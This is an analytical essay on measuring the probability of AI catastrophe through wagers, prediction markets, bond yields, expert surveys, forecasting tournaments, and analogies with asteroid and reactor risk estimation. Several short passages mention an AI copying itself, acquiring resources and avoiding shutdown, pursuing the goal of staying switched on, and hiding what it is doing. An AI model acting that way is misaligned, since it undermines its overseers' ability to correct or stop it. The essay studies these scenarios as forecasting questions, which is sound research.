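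For nine years, nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan. He then announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he had paid Greg Colburn $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date in 2030. With less than four years to go, the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 46% at a 2% real interest rate. If the world survives, Colburn will have borrowed at a real rate of about 19% a year or more.

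### What the wager reveals

Yudkowsky said in the comments on Caplan's announcement that the wager didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", so its terms don't necessarily show that he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 35%. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against a computer beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that he could use their records to keep the world from ending by betting Caplan that it would.

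Even a serious bet of this kind would measure a person's belief poorly. Caplan's side suits someone who thinks doom by 2030 is impossible and also someone who puts it at 30%, which most people would find terrifying. The two sides could haggle over the repayment to find each person's limit, but most of the credences in this debate would lead to similar limits. At a 2% real rate, a lender who saw a 0.01% chance of doom would want at least $129 back for $100, and one who saw a 10% chance would want at least $144, so a thousandfold difference in probability changes the interest rate by only about 0.8 percentage points a year.

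Ordinary credit risk could easily hide a difference that small. One commenter thought the main uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember the debt and bother to pay it. If there is a 20% chance that they won't, the break-even probability at a 2% real rate drops from 35% to 19%. People also differ in how much they value money now over money later. A poor student who expects to be well off by 2030 might value a dollar now twice as much as a dollar then, and could take Yudkowsky's side without any fear of AI.

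The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The bet is financially almost the same as a loan, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a real rate below 5.5% should do that instead, however high their p(doom). The reason to pay Caplan's higher rate is to go on record publicly, and $100 is a small price for a pessimist who wants to do that.

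Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is 90% sure of extinction by 2030. It has much less force against someone at 10%, who thinks there is a 90% chance of having to repay the debt. Many of the people he has in mind also want to spend those years trying to prevent the catastrophe, which going bankrupt wouldn't help them do.

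A reader of Caplan's announcement described an older bet of his own that tests belief in the danger separately from its timing. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if somebody created unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, the bet is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of both happening is less than 1%. The reader could also collect his money if he won, which someone betting directly on doom could not do.

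### Bets on milestones

Bets on what AI will be able to do avoid the problem of collecting winnings, and some have already been resolved. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's estimates of the chance that an AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

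Yudkowsky and Christiano had staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability Christiano had, so an observer who trusted them equally beforehand could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano later called it reasonable not to update much either way, because neither had thought carefully about the question. He had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

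The bet was still useful because Christiano said in advance how losing would change his forecast. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) treats the result as weaker evidence, because the five problems the systems solved, out of six, happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve.

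People who bet against rapid progress have done badly elsewhere too. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu challenged a claim that AI might be only three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Two people accepted their bet in 2022, and Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023. By then Barnett had switched sides. *AI Bet!* describes his bet with Caplan that an AI could get As on five of six of Caplan's economics midterms by January 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class, according to *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*.

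In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, but less than a year later he expected to lose, according to *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

Like other milestone forecasts, these bets bear on when powerful AI will arrive and much less on whether it will be safe. A longer wager, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, deliberately does not test safety. Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically enough by the end of 2044, whether the change is wonderful or terrible.

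### Why a market in extinction gives the wrong price

On most subjects, a prediction market turns many people's bets into something like a probability. If a ticket that pays $1 when a candidate wins sells for 30 cents, traders apparently think the candidate has about a 30% chance of winning.

Suppose a market sells one ticket that pays $1 in ten years if humanity has died out, and another that pays $1 if it hasn't. The first is worth nothing to someone who plans to hold it, even if they think extinction is 50% likely, because they could never spend the dollar. The second is worth as much as a safe bond that pays $1 on the same day, since the bond would be useless after extinction too. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) gives the general rule that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors believe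 about futures in which money still has value. The ticket prices would therefore imply a 0% chance of extinction whatever the traders thought.

A market that pays no interest on stakes can also overstate the chance of extinction. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so nobody should pay more than that for the survival ticket. To cover the $1 payout, somebody else would have to pay at least 32 cents for the extinction ticket. Anyone who did must be trading for fun, to make a point, or in the hope of reselling to someone more frightened. The price would look like a 32% chance of extinction even if every trader thought the chance was zero.

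Long waits also distort ordinary markets. On the site Manifold, a trader thought the market on Christiano's Olympiad bet was mispriced, but complained that correcting the price would lock up his funds for years. Someone replied suggesting interest-free loans, or side markets on what the price would be a few months later. A side market on extinction could pay out beforehand, but it would reward people for predicting other traders' opinions.

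### What interest rates might show

Bond markets are far larger than any prediction market, and some economists think they already contain a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be dead in 20 years have little reason to save for then. Neither do people who expect explosive growth to make them rich. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer more, so real interest rates rise. In a simple version of the standard model:

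r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction, which compounds to 45% over 30 years, would raise it to 5%. Growth of 30% a year, without that risk, would raise it to 31%.

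Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. They offer new evidence for the link between growth and interest rates, drawn from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys covering 89 countries, but rely on earlier studies for the link between the risk of death and saving. Even if they are right, the method can't measure p(doom) by itself, because expecting either catastrophe or rapid growth pushes rates up.

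Critics doubt that interest rates would move as predicted. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that AI might create much better things to buy. A dollar would then be worth more to its owner in the future, so people would save more and rates could fall. In Maresca's (2025) model, households also have a reason to save more, because they are racing to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, but interest rates still rise.

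It is also unclear who would correct the rate if it were wrong. An investor who notices an underpriced share can buy it and profit when others catch on. Someone who privately expects doom can spend their savings, but one person's spending hardly affects the world's supply of capital. They could also bet that rates will rise, but they would profit only if many other people became convinced early enough for them to use the money. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion to the original post, observes that nobody pays financial analysts to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. This lack of incentive is probably the weakest part of the argument, since markets are accurate only where someone profits from correcting them.

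The best evidence so far fits poorly with the simple theory, which predicts that bond yields rise when people expect general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

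In their simplest model, the average release reduced either the yearly growth investors expected, by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance they saw of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. If the second explanation accounted for the whole effect, 30 releases would have cut that yearly chance by almost three points, unless it rose again between releases. It is hard to believe investors started with an estimate that high. Other explanations don't require lower expectations of growth. For example, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer.

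Real interest rates also respond to many other things. *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that yields on inflation-linked US bonds rose sharply after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and again after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Anyone who attributes a rise in rates to fear of AI first has to rule out causes like these.

### What a refusal to bet shows

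Academics who dislike the betting norm can accept that a stake discourages insincere claims and still deny that it is evidence that a claim is true. Colburn's $500 debt suggests that he means what he says, but it is no reason to agree with him. A government that wanted to restrict AI would still owe the public the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

A bet doesn't always show what someone believes, either. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that it is a mistake to consider a bet apart from the rest of a person's finances. An engineer whose savings are all in AI shares might bet that AI progress will stall, purely as insurance. Tabarrok concedes in *Bets and Beliefs* that Smith once arranged two bets so that he couldn't lose, but replies that most personal wagers are too unusual to hedge like this, and that the prospect of betting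 makes people think more carefully before they speak.

Someone may also decline a bet for reasons unrelated to how likely they think a catastrophe is. They may think it wrong to profit from a prediction of mass death, live where gambling is illegal, or have better uses for money that a bet would tie up until 2030. Their employer may object, as the *Times* did with Silver.

Cowen fears that an obligation to bet would become "a tax upon ideas", and says that people's investments are their real bets. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan answers that investments cover only a narrow range of questions. He wants the tax to fall on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when others offer constructive criticism. By that standard, Gowers has no obligation to bet, because he says he is too uncertain to take a position. Huang, who gave a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030,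 should be happy to pay any pessimist with good credit now and be repaid if the world survives.

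## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Organisers of surveys and forecasting tournaments put the same question to many AI researchers or skilled forecasters to learn what they believe as a group. In the largest studies so far, the typical AI researcher gave about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, while the typical superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 well below 1%. Both figures depend heavily on who answered and how the organisers worded the question.

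### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, collected survey responses from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

Respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes. In one, they assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and estimated how likely the long-run effect was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions of this question, chosen at random. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of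 AI* gives both averages and medians.

| Question | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans can't control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high figures. In the first row, the lower half of the answers can't average more than 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27%. The typical researcher says 5%, but a large minority is far more worried.

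The median in the second row is twice as high as in the first, but it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves. Naming a specific way for the disaster to happen may have made it easier to imagine.

Wording had an even bigger effect on forecasts of when AI would surpass people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

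It is also unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. In an October 2025 guide to the survey's methods, Grace acknowledges that extinction may be a small part of what worried them, since some wrote in about other disasters. Headlines about a 5% chance of human extinction therefore go beyond what the researchers said.

A new survey might not give a different median, even though this one is now three years old and AI has improved faster since then than most people expected. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Perhaps researchers think the danger has little to do with how soon such machines arrive. Or perhaps people write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying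 about", in which case it works more like a hedge than a measurement. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not yet published the results when she wrote her guide.

### The researchers who didn't answer

AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15%. Critics suspect that researchers who find talk of AI catastrophe silly were less likely to take part, which would make the profession look more worried than it is.

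Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Her best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents can hardly have joined because they were preoccupied with the subject.

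This makes it unlikely that activists produced the result. It is weaker evidence about people who did not take part because they were dismissive, since nobody knows what they would have answered.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Their true share of the profession would then be:

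(0.58 / 2) / (0.58 / 2 + 0.42) ≈ 41%

The median would fall below 5%, so a fairly ordinary imbalance in response rates could produce the headline figure. Women, for comparison, responded at about two thirds of the usual rate. Such an imbalance is much less likely to explain the finding that many researchers are seriously worried. About 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If only 5% of the profession held that view, those who did would have to have been almost 12 times as likely to reply as their colleagues.

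Other surveys have had different results. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 language-processing researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

### Superforecasters against experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT brought superforecasters together with specialists. They forecast many possible threats to humanity, discussed them in teams and could revise their answers. Grace and colleagues summarise the medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The last column shows how much each median might have differed with another sample of similar people.

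| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Specialists in nuclear or biological threats | 2% | 1–4% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| People who study existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups were small, so the intervals overlap slightly and the true ratio could be much lower or higher.

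Specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics gave almost the same answer as the AI experts, so technical knowledge of AI probably isn't the main reason for the gap. The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have been to an effective altruism meetup (about 42% compared with 9%). People may attend such meetups because they are already worried, or become worried because they attend, and the tournament results can't show which.

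The tournament's organisers had hoped that the groups would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if participants were trying to confirm what they already believed on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Both sides may also have heard most of the arguments before and so had little to learn.

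The institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 superforecasters and domain experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and asked them to work out why they disagreed (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The worried group's median probability for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and again hardly anyone changed their estimate.

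The two sides also worked together to find "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two sides by only about one point.

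The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was evidently about how soon AI could do such damage, and perhaps about extinction in particular. From the 0.12% and 20% figures alone, a reader would have guessed that the sceptics thought AI was basically safe.

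### Which short-term forecasts came true

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
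|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts' views on the speed of AI progress about 65 times as much as the superforecasters'. But the same burst of progress caused all four, so the real ratio is far smaller, though it still favours the experts.

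Both the experts and the superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast was that direct air capture plants would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change.

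The institute had hoped to use these scores to judge whose estimates of extinction to trust, but it found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. People who expect catastrophe and people who don't therefore can't dismiss each other as simply bad at forecasting. However, only a few of the graded questions were about AI, and many concerned things that change slowly, so the institute could have missed a real connection.

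More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability, and the experts gave it 9%.

### Asking the same people again

A single tournament can't show how opinion changes as AI improves. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, points to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has regularly collected economists' predictions of inflation and growth since the 1960s. He thinks forecasts of catastrophe need a similar record.

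In 2025, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to put new rounds of questions to a range of AI experts. One early result was easy to misunderstand. The institute reported that experts gave a 28% chance to a scenario of slow progress by 2030, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform the world. But the experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 28% if they expected that share of the panel to judge it slow. After a critic pointed this out, the institute corrected its description.

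For another of its projects, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters estimated how AI might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They estimated that recent AI capabilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts hadn't expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. Because they had also estimated how crossing it would affect the risk, readers can correct for the mistake about timing, which isn't possible when someone gives only an overall p(doom).

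### Knowing about the danger and worrying about it

Experts may disagree partly because some have read more about AI safety than others. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. The participants rated how well they knew technical terms and how far they agreed with statements about AI risk.

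The least worried people were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among all the participants, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's summary claims that just 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

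Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That would help if people are unworried because they don't know the arguments. But they could instead be unfamiliar with the arguments because they are unworried, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to learn its vocabulary. In addition, most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and they naturally knew the terms and took the risk seriously.

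The survey also suggests that "worried" and "unworried" are crude labels. While 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is a sensible position but would be hard to infer from a p(doom).

A survey at a Harvard lecture in March 2026 shows how self-selection can affect estimates. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He and the physicist Greg Kestin, who moderated the discussion, surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 of about 180 attendees. Before anyone spoke, the median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was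 in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%.

The question was almost the same as AI Impacts' question, but respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Differences in wording can't explain everything, though. The survey also quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement word for word, and 93% of attendees agreed with it before the talk, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

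After the event, the median answer moved up one 20-point range, to 60–80%, but the average rose by only about six points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers' answers changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher figure afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower figure and none gave a higher one. The groups are tiny, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him.

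Before the talk, attendees who knew a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as those who knew little, unlike in Field's survey. Selection could explain this as well. People who know little about AI risk and don't fear it rarely attend a lecture with that title, so the newcomers in the audience were unusually worried.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest effect of question format appeared in surveys of the public that accompanied the XPT. In the first survey, 912 college graduates answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

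In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked them to estimate the risk of extinction by completing the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which was 600,000 times smaller than the earlier AI estimate.

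The result doesn't show that people "really" believe the lower figure. The examples may have pulled the answers down, and a percentage scale may have pulled them up by making anything below 1% feel like zero. The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so it's unclear which mattered more. They could find out by giving one group the same examples as percentages, and another the 1-in-X format with only common events such as rolling a five. Either way, most of these people apparently had no settled estimate.

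Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier polling in which Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was near 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%.

Nobody has run the same experiment on experts, so it isn't known whether they are as suggestible. In the discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's 2023 post about the tournament, an employee said he expected superforecasters and experts to be less affected, because they are more used to probabilities or already had views. A commenter replied that they could be less affected than the public and still be affected a lot. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both groups would be much less suggestible than the public, but their estimates would still end up near 1 in 300,000.

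Grace doubts that her respondents mean probabilities as small as one in a million. A researcher who believed that and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to read as a clumsy way of saying "practically never". Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably come across more examples of rare events, gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest. These are good reasons to think that AI researchers' answers are steadier than the public's, though they don't show that the answers are right.

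### What averaging can fix

The average of many guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, because guesses that are too high partly cancel out those that are too low. On the XPT's short-term questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but no more accurate than a formula that extended existing trends.

But averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the average of N forecasts is:

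σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 people's estimates has a typical error about 55% as large as one person's. Asking 3,000 people hardly improves on that, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. For example, most superforecasters expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, and pooling their forecasts couldn't correct this.

A large sample gives a precise estimate of what a group thinks. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean of 16.2% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. But asking about loss of control instead raised the mean by three points, and the Harvard audience's mean was 34 points higher. The sampling error is small compared with these differences between questions and groups, which have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is.

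People who summarize forecasts also have to choose which kind of average to use. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT forecasts, considers four kinds. If five people put the risk at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%, the median is 3% and the mean is about 12.7%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7% |
| Median | 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, converted to a probability | 1.7% |
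| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 1.4% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. The geometric methods multiply the answers together and take a root, so they are sensitive to very low answers. If the first person had said 0.0001%, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.6%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the analysis leaves zeros out.

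Whether to use the mean or the median depends on what one thinks the answers represent, which the data don't show. Someone who believes that one of the five is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean, which would raise the AI researchers' figure from 5% to 16%. Someone who thinks the 50% came from a person who misunderstood the question would prefer the median. The choice of average can therefore matter more than the difference between two surveys.

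Experts' estimates of the risk differ by factors of hundreds, so they either lack good evidence or don't all read it correctly. Most of the estimates must be far from the truth, and nobody can yet tell which ones. Grace thinks the surveys are still useful, because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that turned out to be false.

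## How other sciences put numbers on disasters that have not happened

Scientists in several other fields routinely publish probabilities for disasters that nobody has seen. Astronomers do it for large asteroid impacts, engineers for reactor meltdowns, and a few physicists have done it for experiments that might destroy the planet. So academics don't object to such probabilities in general, though they don't think they can estimate one for every danger. When the research institute RAND (2024) assessed six catastrophic threats, including AI, asteroids and nuclear war, it set out to estimate their likelihood only "where feasible".

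### From small asteroids to large ones

Nobody has seen an asteroid a kilometre wide hit the Earth, but small ones arrive all the time, and US government sensors record the flash when one explodes in the atmosphere. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) uses 748 of these fireballs and finds that a power law fits their energies over about a thousandfold range. Roughly speaking, impacts with at least ten times the energy are a tenth as common. Astronomers can extend the same kind of line to impacts too rare for anyone to have recorded. In terms of diameter D, the yearly number of impacts is:

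N(larger than D) = N(larger than 10 m) × (D / 10 m)^−b

The answer depends heavily on the slope b. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026), which compares models with records of fireballs, flashes on the Moon and fresh lunar craters, lists slopes of 2.28 and 2.70 among others. If an object at least 10 metres wide hits the Earth every ten years, one at least a kilometre wide hits about every 360,000 years with the first slope and every 2.5 million years with the second. The interval between 10-metre impacts is also uncertain. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) puts it at about 17 years, while fireball records suggest about ten.

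Extrapolation alone would give astronomers fairly weak estimates for large impacts, but they can also look for large asteroids before any arrive. In 2001, *Solar System Objects Observed in the SDSS Commissioning Data* used a new sky survey to show that extrapolation had overestimated the number of asteroids wider than a kilometre by a factor of about ten. It put impacts of that size at roughly one every million years. Surveys have since found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids that large, and none of those found is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

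One impact by a kilometre-wide object every million years is a 0.01% chance per century. Ord's estimate of one in a million for an existential catastrophe from an impact is much lower, partly because astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids and partly because humanity would probably survive such an impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept asteroid estimates but argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the method doesn't carry over to AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and governance. Someone could still plot AI incidents by the damage they caused and extend the line to extinction. This might work for somewhat larger versions of familiar incidents, such as a cyberattack that costs ten times as much as the worst so far, but it would probably fail for a takeover. A large asteroid follows the same laws of motion as a small one,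 while a highly capable AI system may behave quite differently from a weak one, for instance by hiding what it is doing. AI also has no equivalent of the telescope survey that corrected the asteroid estimates, because nobody can count superintelligent systems before one exists.

### How an asteroid's chance of impact rose to 3% and collapsed

Astronomers use a particular asteroid's orbit to calculate the probability that it will hit the Earth. A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) estimates that it is 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to cause severe damage to a local region. The probability of impact passed 1% at the end of January 2025. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026)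 reports that it became the first asteroid since Apophis in 2004 to go above level 2 on the Torino scale, which rates impact threats from 0 to 10.

The table gives the probabilities in NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| Early February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
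| 20 February | 0.28% |
| Late February | 0.004% |

Impact probabilities usually climb and then suddenly collapse, so the drop in NASA's figure doesn't mean that the earlier estimate was a false alarm. Early observations leave a long stretch of space in which the asteroid could be on the day, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that stretch that the Earth fills. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if every position were equally likely, 3.1% would correspond to a stretch of about 410,000 kilometres. If new observations cut that stretch in half, the probability doubles to 6.2% if the Earth is still inside it and falls to zero if the Earth is outside. Of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1%, about 97 should go on to miss.

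The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 again in February 2026. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the new data rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

The impact estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 was credible because the physics is well known and anyone with a good telescope could add evidence. ESA's probability peaked at 2.8% on the same day as NASA's 3.1%, and both agencies then lowered their figures together. People forecasting AI risk have no observations that move their estimates together in this way, and four months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) barely narrowed their differences.

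### Fault trees and event trees

Nuclear reactors are a closer comparison to AI than asteroids are, because people build reactors and can make mistakes. No large commercial reactor had melted down when engineers first estimated the chance of it, so they combined the recorded failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main tools. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it.

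Suppose a reactor has a 10% chance each year of losing power from the grid. It has two backup generators, and each fails to start 2% of the time. A fault tree for "no backup power" has two branches. Both generators might fail separately, with a chance of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Or a single cause, such as a flood, might disable both, with a chance of, say, 0.1%. Adding the branches gives about 0.14%. Suppose also that staff have a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The event tree for losing grid power is then:

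| Backup power | Power restored in time | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (99.86%) | Not needed | Safe | 9.986% |
| Fails (0.14%) | Yes (90%) | Safe | 0.0126% |
| Fails (0.14%) | No (10%) | Core damage | 0.0014% |

The chance of core damage is about one in 71,000 per year. An engineer who left out floods would have estimated one in 250,000, even with perfect data on the generators. Most of the risk in this example comes from floods, the shared cause, which are also the easiest part to overlook and the hardest to find statistics for.

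### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

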